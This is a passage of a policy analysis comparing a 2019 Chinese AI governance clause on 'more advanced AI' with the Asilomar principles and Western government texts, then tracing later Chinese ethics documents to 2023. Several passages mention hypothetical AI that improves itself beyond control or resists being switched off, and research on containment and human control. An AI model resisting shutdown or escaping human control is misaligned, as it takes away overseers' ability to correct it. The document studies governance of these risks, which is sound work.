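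The clause also lacks the Asilomar rule about expected impact. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a billion people counts as a million expected deaths. Under the Asilomar rule, a disaster that most experts think unlikely can still deserve more effort than a common but minor fault. A ministry could comply with the Chinese clause while spending a little on studying future AI and a great deal on promoting it.

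The principle on self-improvement covers AI that makes better versions of itself, each more able to make the next, and AI that multiplies by copying itself. It is the only one of the five that requires controls on a type of system defined by how it works. The closest equivalent in the Governance Principles is the fifth principle, under which all AI systems should become more controllable. That would include self-improving systems, but it gives no reason to treat them more strictly than other AI systems.

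The texts are closer on the common good. The clause ends with benefit to society in New America's translation, and with benefit to humankind in the Chinese copy from Sun Yat-sen University. The committee's introduction refers to a shared future for humanity. The Asilomar principles contrast the common good with the interests of a single state, but neither the clause nor the introduction does. That contrast would have been awkward in a document meant to help carry out a national plan for leadership in AI.

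None of the five principles calls for research, which is the clause's main recommendation. The closest match is the second Asilomar principle, which calls for investment in AI to come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Its sample questions include how to make future systems robust and how to update the law to keep pace with AI and manage its risks. The question about the law is close to agile governance. Unlike the committee, the Asilomar participants tied research to funding.

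### Capability caution and the missing ceiling

The committee put no upper limit on "more advanced" AI, so the clause will still apply if AI one day far exceeds human ability. Its scope is as open as that of the Asilomar principle on capability caution.

The clause sets no ceiling on what AI could do, but it also doesn't warn people against assuming one. An official who is sure that machines will never reason as well as people can follow the clause to the letter by studying the slightly better systems of the next few years. The Asilomar principle on capability caution is aimed at this kind of confidence. The missing warning affects the clause's own request for foresight, because anyone who judges risks in advance has to assume something about what future AI will be able to do.

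Some of the people who signed the Asilomar principles had doubts about this one. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI, which would distract people from job losses and terrorists who might misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended it by comparing it to cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case by default. He argued that if people prepare for AI of the greatest possible ability and turn out to be wrong, they will still be in good shape.

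Weld's objection mostly does not apply to the clause, since "more advanced" implies no date and no particular level of ability. The clause does not meet Yampolskiy's standard that people should prepare for the most capable AI, because the committee left researchers free to choose which future systems to study.

### What Chinese readers knew of Asilomar

China had almost no part in writing the principles. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the search company Baidu, is the only person listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) with a post at a Chinese company. Fuxin Li had a doctorate from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works, but had moved to Oregon State University. None of the biographies gives a current post at a mainland Chinese university or in the Chinese government. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists Ng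 only on a panel about automation and work, not in the sessions on superintelligence.

The text soon reached China. 人工智能的伦理和价值观 ("The ethics and values of AI"), an undated post on the programmers' site CSDN, prints all 23 principles in English and Chinese. Its introduction gives a total of more than 2,000 signatories, including 844 AI and robotics experts. The institute's page gives later totals of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, so the introduction was probably written early in the signature drive. In May 2017, the institute also published *AI Open Letter Chinese*, a translation of an earlier letter on research priorities.

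The best evidence that people near the committee knew the Asilomar text is Zeng's survey of 27 sets of principles. Zeng and colleagues listed Asilomar first and had plainly read it closely. They noted that it separates transparency after a failure from transparency in court, a distinction that most other codes blur, and cited it for the view that self-improvement in an advanced AI system calls for great caution. So at least one committee member knew the strictest of the five longer-term principles six months before the clause appeared. By April 2019 Zeng and colleagues also had an online platform where users could compare such texts paragraph by paragraph.

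Zeng also had personal contact with the Asilomar circle. In January 2019 the institute held a follow-up conference on beneficial AGI. Gronlund's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019) records that it took place in Puerto Rico, not at Asilomar. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Possible Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* lists Zeng on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, Irina Higgins and Nick Bostrom, moderated by Joshua Tenenbaum. Of the five, only Bengio, Bostrom and Tenenbaum had been at Asilomar. Tse's bilingual slides on AGI were probably for the same 2019 conference.

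Zeng was a fellow of the Berggruen Institute in 2018–19, according to the philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, and the institute's chairman and president had both attended the 2017 conference. This further link is weak evidence, since they may never have discussed the conference with him.

Tan, who was outside Zeng's circle, had mentioned the Asilomar principles to national legislators in 2018, though not the part on superintelligence. Other committee members had therefore probably at least heard of them. No committee member is known to have signed them.

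### Losses in translation

Readers who relied on the Chinese version got a weaker text. The same translation, with the same small typing errors, appears in the CSDN post and in *Asilomar AI Principles*, an undated bilingual handout on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website. It turns the capability caution principle into advice to avoid "overly high" assumptions (*guogao jiashe*) about the upper limits of future AI. This nearly reverses the meaning, because the English principle warns at least as much against setting the limit too low. The translator also applied the lack of consensus to the advice itself, as if experts disagreed about whether to be cautious.

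Two other principles are somewhat weaker in the Chinese version. The principle on risks requires people to plan in a targeted way and try to reduce "foreseeable" impacts, but it omits the rule that effort should match expected impact. On the common good, the English allows the development of superintelligence "only" in the service of shared ideals, while the Chinese states that its development is for that purpose, which reads as a description rather than a restriction.

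A committee member who knew only this version would have had little reason to write a rule about proportion or ceilings. The translation cannot explain the other gaps. It keeps "catastrophic", refers plainly to risks to "the survival or extinction of humankind" (*renlei cunwang*), and demands strict safety and control standards for self-improving systems. Its first principle is blunter than the original, translating "undirected intelligence" as intelligence that is not under human control. Chinese words for severe risk and loss of control were available, but the committee did not use them in the clause.

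### Knowledge and borrowing

The evidence that the clause borrows from the Asilomar principles is weak, even if its drafters knew them. The Chinese version of Asilomar translates "advanced AI" as *gaoji rengong zhineng*, and the clause uses the same phrase with *geng* ("more") in front, but this is the ordinary Chinese for "advanced AI". The clause also shares the aim of benefiting people, which appears in AI codes of every kind.

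Shared unusual features would be better evidence of borrowing, because two groups of drafters are unlikely to come up with them independently. Asilomar has several unusual features, including the warning about upper limits on AI capabilities, the link between effort and expected impact, the controls on self-improving AI and the opposition to an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. None of these appears in the clause or elsewhere in the Governance Principles, so they provide no evidence that the committee worked directly from the Asilomar text.

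Indirect influence from the Asilomar principles is more plausible. Most codes in Zeng's survey ignored superintelligence, but the Asilomar principles addressed it, and they may have prompted the idea of long-term planning that probably reached the clause through the Beijing AI Principles. If so, Asilomar helped put the subject on the agenda, though the wording came from China. Zeng could also have arrived at the subject on his own, since his group's broader interest in harmony between humans and AI has no precedent in the Asilomar principles.

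The survey's own method would separate the two texts. Zeng and colleagues searched for the topic with the keywords "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". The last Asilomar principle contains one of these keywords, but the clause contains none, so with the basic keyword list Zeng's own program would have counted the Governance Principles among the codes that omit the subject.

### Dilution or the price of inclusion

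One can read the milder wording as diluting a warning. A Chinese official who read the Asilomar principles would learn that hundreds of AI researchers took human extinction seriously enough to plan against it, but would learn from the clause only that future AI has risks worth studying, which is true of almost any technology. The need to agree on a text does not fully excuse this. The Asilomar principles kept the words "catastrophic or existential" even though each principle needed 90% support and people from Google, Facebook, IBM and Baidu took part.

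The other reading is that the committee kept the wording mild because a sentence about extinction might have kept the whole subject out of a text issued under a ministry. The people at Asilomar spoke for themselves and could choose whether to sign, while the committee's members were writing guidance that officials would present as China's position. Li Renhan, for one, thought that people exaggerated how uncontrollable AI was.

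Later statements by committee members give this second reading some support. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, quotes Zeng's warning to the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause "the extinction of humankind". Xue Lan, the committee's chair, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science*, published in Chinese by Tsinghua University, on extreme AI risks, including an irreversible loss of human control. Both men were evidently willing to use strong language in their own names. But these statements came years after the clause, when AI was far more capable, and may reflect a change of mind.

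The earlier texts do not support the assumption, shared by both readings, that someone had a stronger sentence in 2019 and gave it up. Zeng's 2018 paper already used the phrase "potential risks", in an academic setting where nobody had to negotiate each word. The Beijing principle, as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published it, named AGI and superintelligence but did not mention catastrophe or extinction. The severe terms were therefore absent before the committee issued anything, and only the names of the future systems disappeared between May and June. It is plausible that those names were dropped to get the clause included. The simpler explanation for the missing talk of catastrophe is that Zeng's group had never written about the subject in that way.

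## The clause beside Western government texts

The Asilomar participants spoke only for themselves, so it is fairer to compare the clause with what Western governments and their advisers published at about the same time. White House officials and an expert group in Brussels had already written about AGI and its dangers in more detail, so the clause did not put China ahead of the West on the risks of future AI. Nor did it merely repeat what every government wrote in those years, since the OECD and G20 principles, which are closest in form to the Chinese ones, left the subject out.

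This section compares whether each text mentions AI beyond present systems, what it requires or recommends, who is expected to act, and what authority it has.

### The White House report of 2016

The earliest of these texts is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. One of the council's subcommittees, with members from about 20 departments and agencies, wrote the report after five public workshops and 161 written public comments.

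The officials, whose main term for AGI was "General AI", described in a White House document on AI how AI that designs better AI might quickly move far ahead of people. In the worst scenario, they wrote, humans would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The document appeared more than two and a half years before the clause.

The officials agreed with what they took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away, and noted that an explosive growth in intelligence might not be possible. In a covering letter, two senior advisers to President Obama called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or before late 2036.

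They concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that, for the time being, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears are justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, which would also prepare it to handle worse ones. It should also pay for research on what AI might be able to do in the longer term and how to manage the problems this could bring.

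The argument holds only as far as the problems of present AI resemble those of later AI. Work on privacy would do little about a system that resists being switched off. The officials partly allowed for this by adding research on longer-term capabilities, which is very close to what the committee asked for in the clause.

Unlike the committee, they also proposed a way to carry out the foresight. At the workshops and meetings, officials asked researchers how a government could tell that General AI was approaching. Some researchers would watch for a single system that handles broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine housework as well as a person. Others would watch for one method that replaces several separate ones, or for solutions to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a machine applies what it learned in one task to another.

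The officials assigned their own subcommittee to watch for such milestones, report regularly to senior leaders, and update the list as expert opinion changed. They also recommended monitoring milestones in other countries and asked companies to tell the government when a milestone was likely soon.

The officials knew that forecasts of this kind have a poor record. They cited a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. In another review, of 95 predictions from 1950 to 2012, most forecasters had expected General AI within the next 20 years. The officials therefore preferred surveys repeated often enough to show how opinion is changing. This is a good practical reason for research to be "continuing", as the committee put it in the clause.

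The public responses help explain why the officials took a middle course. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of several. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for a book on superintelligence, wanted research on how to stop a highly capable system in an emergency. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, responded that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, told officials to avoid alarming language. MIRI, which is far more worried than most about superintelligence, still called the White House report "very promising".

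The report carried more official weight than the clause because government officials wrote it and the president's office published it. But its recommendations were not binding, and the Obama administration left office about three months later.

### The expert group in Brussels

The closest counterpart of the Governance Committee was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 experts whom the European Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out on 18 December 2018, six months before the clause. Like the Chinese principles, the draft had official sponsorship but no legal force. It carried a disclaimer that its views were the group's own and not an official position of the Commission.

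The draft includes a short section on "Potential longer-term concerns". The group notes that all current AI works only in particular domains, then gives three examples of what might come later: AI with conscious experience, AI that makes moral judgements and acts on them by itself, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote on the last example, the group explains that an AGI might build a more powerful successor, and that human values could be lost in the process even if the original designers had built them in carefully.

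The group argues that such systems may be very improbable but could in some cases do very great harm, which resembles the Asilomar rule on expected impact. It therefore recommends spending resources on "minimizing epistemic indeterminacy about long-term risks", meaning finding out more about them. The clause contains much the same request, but the group also names the systems and gives a reason.

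The members disagreed about how worrying these things were. They opened the section with a notice that it had been "highly controversial" among them, and asked the public for comments. Scepticism about AGI was common in Brussels. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a task force at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, Renda (2019) found nothing in current AI to suggest that AGI was imminent, and complained about "self-proclaimed 'experts'" who warned that robots would take over the world.

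The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records more than 500 comments on the draft. The EU's high-level group presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, ten weeks before the Governance Principles. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) found that the final version kept many of the draft's core elements in a more streamlined form.

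The passage on longer-term concerns survived in the final version, but it was shorter and milder. In it, the group calls for "regular assessments" of such concerns because their impact could be high and their development is uncertain. AGI and superintelligence appear only in a footnote, with the remark that many people consider them unrealistic. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), people liked the guidelines for being practical and giving developers concrete advice, to which speculation about distant systems added little.

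The named systems therefore lost prominence in Brussels too, between December and April, much as they disappeared in China between the Beijing principle of May and the clause of June. The disagreement in Brussels is on record and probably explains the change there. This makes disagreement a somewhat more believable explanation for the Chinese wording too, although the two groups worked separately and the Governance Committee published no notice of disagreement.

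Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the European group, was not proud of the guidelines but still thought them the best text of their kind in the world. "The United States and China have nothing comparable", he wrote in April 2019, before either of the Chinese sets of principles appeared, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. The comparison was fair for the guidelines as a whole, which included a detailed checklist for developers, but the White House report had already covered future AI in more depth than the final guidelines did.

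### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, with the support of its 36 member countries and six others. The principles are an OECD Recommendation, which is not legally binding but carries more weight than an expert group's advice because governments themselves adopt it and expect one another to follow it.

The OECD text consists of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. None of them mentions AGI, superintelligence or AI more advanced than what existed at the time. One principle is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. This would apply to a much more capable system once somebody built it, but it does not require anyone to study such a system beforehand. The text uses the phrase "long-term" only to describe public investment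 in AI research.

The OECD also asks governments to support an "agile transition" of AI from research into use, and to review and adapt their rules as they go. The eighth Governance Principle, on agile governance, covers the same subject. The committee then added the clause, which has no equivalent in the OECD text.

China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD. G20 ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached a set of AI principles to their joint statement. They took these principles from the OECD, so the G20 text did not cover future AI either. Eight days later, the Governance Committee published a document that did.

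This timing is good evidence that the clause was not standard diplomatic language, because China had just accepted an international model without such a sentence and the committee's text contained one anyway. The committee had been drafting since at least May and had probably almost finished, so the timing doesn't show that the clause was a reply to the G20, only that the committee didn't remove it to match the international text.

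The OECD and G20 principles may omit more advanced AI because dozens of countries had to accept every sentence, and drafters tend to leave out whatever a few countries might dispute. The omission doesn't necessarily mean that these governments had dismissed the subject. The Chinese committee had fewer people to satisfy, with seven members and the backing of one ministry.

### American guidance in 2019 and 2020

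Under President Trump, US officials treated future AI as a matter for researchers rather than regulators. In February 2019, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to prioritize AI research, improve access to data and computing, lead on technical standards and prepare workers for AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) then set out the research priorities. Its covering letter is dated 21 June 2019, four days after the release of the Governance Principles.

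One part of the plan has the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It begins with the possibility that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", which the Asilomar principles also cover. The plan calls for four kinds of research to keep such systems safe:

- designs that let a system check whether its behaviour still fits the goals its makers gave it
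- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for a system to infer what its users value or intend
- values that provably survive when the system rewrites itself

This is far more specific than the clause. It names a type of system, explains what makes it dangerous and lists technical problems to work on. The passage also appears in the plan's first version, from 2016, so it was not a response to events in 2019. The officials who revised the plan added a related call for methods of safe AI creation, evaluation, deployment and "containment" that would keep up with AI's growing capability.

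The plan also weakens one explanation for why the Chinese committee did not name AGI, which is that listing a state research goal among the risks would have been awkward. The American plan included research on "general-purpose artificial intelligence" among its long-term investments and self-improving AI among its safety problems. So the awkwardness could be overcome, although American research officials were not under the same pressure to match their leaders' wording.

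The plan applied to federal agencies that fund research. It did not define specific research agendas for them, and it was "by design" only about research, with no recommendations on policy or regulation. Still, it gave agencies that followed it a reason to fund work on these problems, whereas the clause gave Chinese agencies no such reason.

In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' budgets and rules, issued a memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI applications. The memorandum covers narrow, or specialised, AI. It explicitly places "strong" or "general" AI, which could equal or outdo people in many fields or improve its own abilities, "beyond the scope of this Memorandum". It was the most forceful of the American texts because agencies had to draw up plans to comply with it.

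### Britain's strategy of 2021

The British government was the most direct. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it wrote that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" here means that the system's goals do not match those of people. The government made this statement in the main text, as its own view and not that of outside experts.

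The strategy also gave the Office for AI, a unit shared by two ministries, the job of coordinating the assessment of long-term AI safety and risks across government. Officials were also to work with defence and national security bodies and leading researchers to find out what the public sector could do to reduce catastrophic risks. These were promises to assess and understand the problem, and the strategy placed no legal duty on developers of AGI.

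The British strategy came more than two years after the clause, and language models had improved a great deal in between, so it is not good evidence of what was normal in 2019. It is better compared with the Ethical Norms, which the Governance Committee published three days after the strategy. The principle of agile governance in the Ethical Norms no longer mentioned more advanced AI. By then the British government was clearly ahead of the committee on this subject. Two years later it hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration.

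### Weighing the two claims

Two Western legislatures had also addressed the subject before the clause was published. The European Parliament accepted in its February 2017 resolution on robotics that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles, including those on superintelligence and existential risk. Neither resolution created binding rules.

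| Text | AI beyond present systems | What it asks for | Of whom | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | General AI, superintelligence | Research and monitoring of milestones | Federal agencies and companies | Official report, not binding |
| EU expert group's draft, December 2018 | Self-improving AGI, conscious AI, AI moral agents | Resources to learn about long-term risks | People and organisations that develop or use AI | Experts' draft for consultation |
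| EU expert group's guidelines, April 2019 | AGI and superintelligence, in a footnote | Regular assessments | The same | Experts' advice |
| OECD principles, May 2019 | None | Nothing on future AI | Governments and those who develop or run AI | Non-binding recommendation by governments |
| G20 principles, June 2019 | None | Nothing on future AI | The same | Ministers' statement, not binding |
| The clause, 17 June 2019 | "More advanced" AI | Continuing research and foresight | Everyone involved in AI development | Experts' principles under a ministry |
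| US research plan, 21 June 2019 | Self-improving AI | Four kinds of safety research | Federal research agencies | Guide to research spending |
| US memorandum, November 2020 | General AI, only to exclude it | Nothing on future AI | Federal regulators | Instructions to agencies |
| UK strategy, September 2021 | AGI | Assessment of long-term risks | Government bodies | Government policy |

The claim that China went further is true only in comparison with the OECD and G20. The White House text, the European experts' draft and the American research plan all described the AI they referred to and how it might go wrong, while the Chinese committee's clause described neither.

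The claim still fails when texts of the same kind are compared. Among national plans, the American research plan addressed the safety of self-improving AI in 2016, but the State Council's plan a year later did not discuss the risks of AGI.

The two expert groups are more evenly matched, because the Chinese reference is more prominent than the European one but less precise. The Europeans named AGI in their final guidelines, but in a footnote to a list of examples, well away from their main requirements for trustworthy AI. The Chinese committee put future AI into one of its eight principles but did not say what kind of AI it meant.

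The committee also expressed less doubt about the subject. The White House officials wrote of "speculative" risks that should not drive policy, and the European experts wrote that many people found the whole idea unrealistic. The clause has no such qualification, probably because hardly anyone would dispute that more advanced AI has potential risks. It is less likely that the committee left one out because it was more convinced of the danger.

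The claim that the clause was typical is not much stronger. Most of the texts in the table mention advanced AI in some way, but these are prominent texts, and several were included because they discuss the subject, so the proportion means little. The survey by Zeng and his colleagues is a better guide to what was usual, and most of the codes it covered did not mention the subject. A sentence on future AI was also unusual in a short list of principles with government backing, as the OECD and G20 texts show.

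The clause's remedy is typical of the Western documents that discussed future AI. Officials and experts in Washington, Brussels and Beijing all treated such AI as something to study, and none of them proposed limiting its development or requiring developers to show first that a system is safe.

### Superintelligence and human control in 2026

By late 2026 the leaders of both the United States and Britain were using this vocabulary, but in different senses. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Official American usage therefore no longer reserves the word for AI that far exceeds human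 ability. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement of 30 November from the Prime Minister's Office, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to seek an agreement on human oversight and the disclosure of risks during its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose 2019 AI principles left out future AI.

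## How the wording was reused and changed, 2021–2023

Between 2021 and 2023, Chinese officials reused much of the Governance Principles, including the clause's ending, but their main documents on AI ethics and governance left out the request for research on more advanced AI. A new phrase, that AI must always be under human control, spread instead. China did endorse research on the risks of future systems in November 2023, when it signed the declaration of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England.

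### The Ethical Norms of 2021

The Governance Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) published its Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. According to the opening lines of the Chinese text, the norms are partly meant to "refine and implement" (*xihua luoshi*) the Governance Principles. The norms are far more detailed than the principles. Six basic norms apply to everyone who works with AI, and 18 others apply to people who manage, develop, supply or use it. Management here includes strategic planning, making rules and allocating resources, so much of it is government work.

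Article 5, the first of the norms for managers, covers agile governance. The committee kept the call to respect the natural laws of AI's development and asked managers to understand AI's "potential and limitations", keep improving how they govern, and not lose touch with reality or rush for quick results. It dropped the sentence on more advanced AI, and the Chinese word for "future", *weilai*, does not appear anywhere in the norms.

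Part of the clause's content survives in Article 8, on preventing risks, where the committee asks managers to do more *yanpan* ("study and judgement") of the potential risks of AI's development. *Yanpan* combines the first character of *yanjiu* ("research") with the last character of *yupan* ("advance judgement"), both from the clause, but leaves out the character that means "in advance". The omission may not have been deliberate, because *yanpan* is a common word in official documents.

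Article 8 is stronger than the clause in practical terms, because it also calls for monitoring, regular assessment, an early-warning mechanism and a better ability to deal with risks. Its call for "bottom-line thinking" uses a Communist Party expression for preparing for the worst case. The potential risks of AI's development could include those of AGI. But managers could follow the article by watching only the systems already on the market, while it was much harder to follow the clause that way.

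Under the sixth basic norm, people should see ethical problems objectively and "not underestimate or exaggerate" ethical risks. In practice, this may work against warnings about AGI. AGI does not exist, so nobody can point to past accidents with it, and sceptics can easily call such warnings exaggerated. Dismissing the risks of AGI altogether would also break the norm, but the committee did not explain how to tell a fair estimate from an exaggerated one.

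No drafter is known to have explained why the reference to more advanced AI was dropped. The drafters may have been focused on current problems, since the committee's release lists privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as the public concerns they considered. The format may also have contributed. The committee assigned duties to people according to what they do with AI, and nobody supplies or uses a system that has not been built. This explains the norms on management less well, because strategic planners do have to think about later systems.

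The omission did not cancel the clause. The committee wrote the norms to carry out the Governance Principles, which it did not withdraw. More than a year later, *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022) still listed both documents among China's national guidelines on AI ethics. The committee also promised to revise the norms as AI develops, so it could have added the subject later.

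The norms did introduce a general limit on research. Article 10 prohibits AI research and development that violates ethics, whereas none of the eight principles of 2019 ruled out a line of research. The article does not specify which research it covers, and it is not legally binding. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, notes that the norms specify neither enforcement nor punishments. The AGORA database labels the norms as proposed but not yet enacted, although their last article puts them into effect on the day of publication. It lists the Governance Principles as enacted, even though they have no more legal force.

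### Human control in Chinese and in English

The fourth basic norm contains the phrase that later Chinese documents repeated most closely, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". In 2019 the committee had asked for AI to be "controllable", which is a quality of the system. The 2021 sentence that ends with this phrase instead gives people full power to make their own decisions, and the right to refuse an AI service and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time.

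The second half of the clause and the phrase in the norms both begin with the eight characters 确保人工智能始终, "ensure that AI always". The clause continues with AI developing in a direction that benefits humankind, and the norms continue with human control. The shared opening is too common to show that the committee was adapting its earlier sentence. The two aims are different, because people could keep full control of an AI system and use it to do harm, and a system could in theory benefit people while ignoring their instructions. The new phrase forbids the second case, but the clause does not.

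The English translation of the *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in AGORA slightly changes the rule by requiring AI to be under "meaningful human control". The Chinese text has no word for "meaningful", and CSET's translation correctly has only "human control".

"Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. It has no single agreed definition, but it usually means that a person must understand what a weapon is likely to do and have the time and authority to stop it. A soldier who approves every target that a computer suggests, without checking, would not meet this standard. The English phrase is stricter than the Chinese in this respect, because the Chinese could be read as requiring only that a person be formally in charge. It is looser in another, because a system can act on its own most of the time and still be under meaningful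 control.

The added word, "meaningful", fits Zeng's usage. Describing a foreign ministry paper in his 2022 article, Zeng wrote that AI should remain under "meaningful human control", though the paper's English text refers only to "the control of humans". The translation of the norms that AGORA reprints dates from two days after their release, so someone close to him may have written it. This is a guess, since many specialists in AI ethics use the same term.

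The translations also differ on stopping an AI system. People have the right to "suspend" it in AGORA's version and to "terminate" it in CSET's. "Suspend" is closer to the Chinese word, *zhongzhi* (中止), which means breaking off something under way. The word for ending something for good, 终止, sounds the same but begins with a different character.

These rights are the best guide to what the committee meant by control. Most of them suit a person using a product, such as a customer who would rather speak to a human. The right to halt a system at any time would also matter for much more capable AI, since a system that resisted being switched off would violate the norm. The committee did not discuss how developers could prevent such resistance, the kind of problem that research under the clause might have covered.

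### Two documents of 2022

On 20 March 2022, the state news agency published the first of two official texts that year, a set of opinions on science and technology ethics from the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council. The opinions carried far more authority than anything from the Governance Committee. They cover all of science and name AI as a priority field alongside life science and medicine, according to CSET's English translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025).

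The opinions list agile governance as one of the five requirements for governing science. For this requirement, the party and government want early warning and tracking of ethical risks, and they want officials to adjust rules in good time. The Chinese text uses *yanpan* here, as the committee did in Article 8. The opinions also call for "forward-looking research" (*qianzhan yanjiu*) on ethical problems in innovation, and for universities, companies and other institutions to follow the latest developments in emerging technologies and propose responses to the risks.

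This is the closest match in either 2022 document to the clause's call for foresight. It is also more practical, because it names the kinds of institution that should do the work. But it covers science in general. The opinions do not mention AGI or more advanced AI, so an institution could carry out the instruction by studying gene editing, for example.

Unlike the clause, the opinions allow authorities to stop research that breaks the ethics rules, take back its funding and temporarily bar the people responsible from government-funded projects. Institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research must set up review committees.

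In October 2023 the science ministry and nine other departments issued detailed rules for these reviews, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Before development begins, outside experts must review some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health.

This came closer to a precautionary rule for advanced AI than any other Chinese measure of the period. Officials would have to decide only whether a system was highly autonomous and dangerous, not whether it was AGI. A very capable system that gave advice and left every decision to people might therefore escape the outside review. Concordia AI also found some of the categories unclear and thought the value of the rules would depend on how strictly officials enforced them.

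The second text of 2022 was a foreign ministry position paper on AI ethics. China submitted it on 16 November to a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Wang, 2022, *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, China Daily). In it, the ministry told governments what they should require of AI developers.

The ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), in AGORA's English text, asks governments to keep "worst-case scenarios" in mind, identify potential ethical risks, set up early warning and apply agile governance. Much of this follows Article 8 of the Ethical Norms, and "worst-case scenarios" is probably a translation of "bottom-line thinking". The ministry also wants AI to be "always under the control of humans". That phrase had passed from an expert committee's norms into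 Chinese diplomacy within 14 months.

More advanced AI is missing here as well. The closest wording is a request that developers avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. This implies that some technologies are not ready yet and is firmer than a request for research. But it restricts only their use, so a developer could still build a dangerous system if it delayed the release. The research the ministry recommends is on basic questions of AI ethics and law.

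### General AI at the Politburo

The Chinese leadership raised the subject of general AI five months later, on 28 April 2023, when the Politburo met under Xi Jinping to discuss the economy. According to Xinhua's English report, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the leaders attached importance to developing "artificial general intelligence", creating a good environment for innovation and "remaining on high alert against risks".

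In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Heide calls this the first time the published summary of a Politburo meeting promoted general AI. Heide explains that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or "general-purpose" AI, which would include the chatbots and other large models that had just become popular. The state-run Economic Daily described it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which would fit AGI but doesn't specify a level of ability.

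The warning about risk is milder in Chinese. The phrase 重视防范风险 means "attach importance to preventing risks" and does not mention high alert. The leaders did not say which risks they meant. They made the remark in a passage on modernising industry, just after calling for more charging stations for electric vehicles, so it reads mainly as economic policy.

Unlike the clause, the Politburo's remark used a term that can mean AGI, which the committee had avoided, and put development first and risk last. This fits the idea that naming AGI as a danger would have been awkward in 2019, although the remark came four years later, after ChatGPT had changed the debate.

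Local policy did include research on the risks. In the weeks after the meeting, the Beijing city government issued plans to help companies obtain computing power and data for large models. The city also wanted independent organisations to develop tests for such models and, according to Heide, seemed keen on more work on "intent alignment", methods to make AI do what people intend. The clause had never named a specific research topic like this one, but alignment was a small part of plans mainly about building more powerful systems.

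Chinese diplomats used stronger language that summer. In July the United Nations Security Council held a briefing on AI and invited Zeng as one of the experts. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun (2023), warned in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* that AI's effects might exceed "human cognitive boundaries" and that it must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can press a stop button at critical moments.

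The ambassador said the aim was to ensure that AI "always benefits humanity", which is also how the clause ends. He went further than the 2022 position paper by asking leading companies to avoid developing, as well as using, technologies that might have serious negative consequences. But he did not mention AGI, and the harms he listed were mostly familiar, such as loss of privacy, false information, lost jobs and misuse by terrorists. His speech also committed the government to less than a policy document would have.

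### The Global AI Governance Initiative

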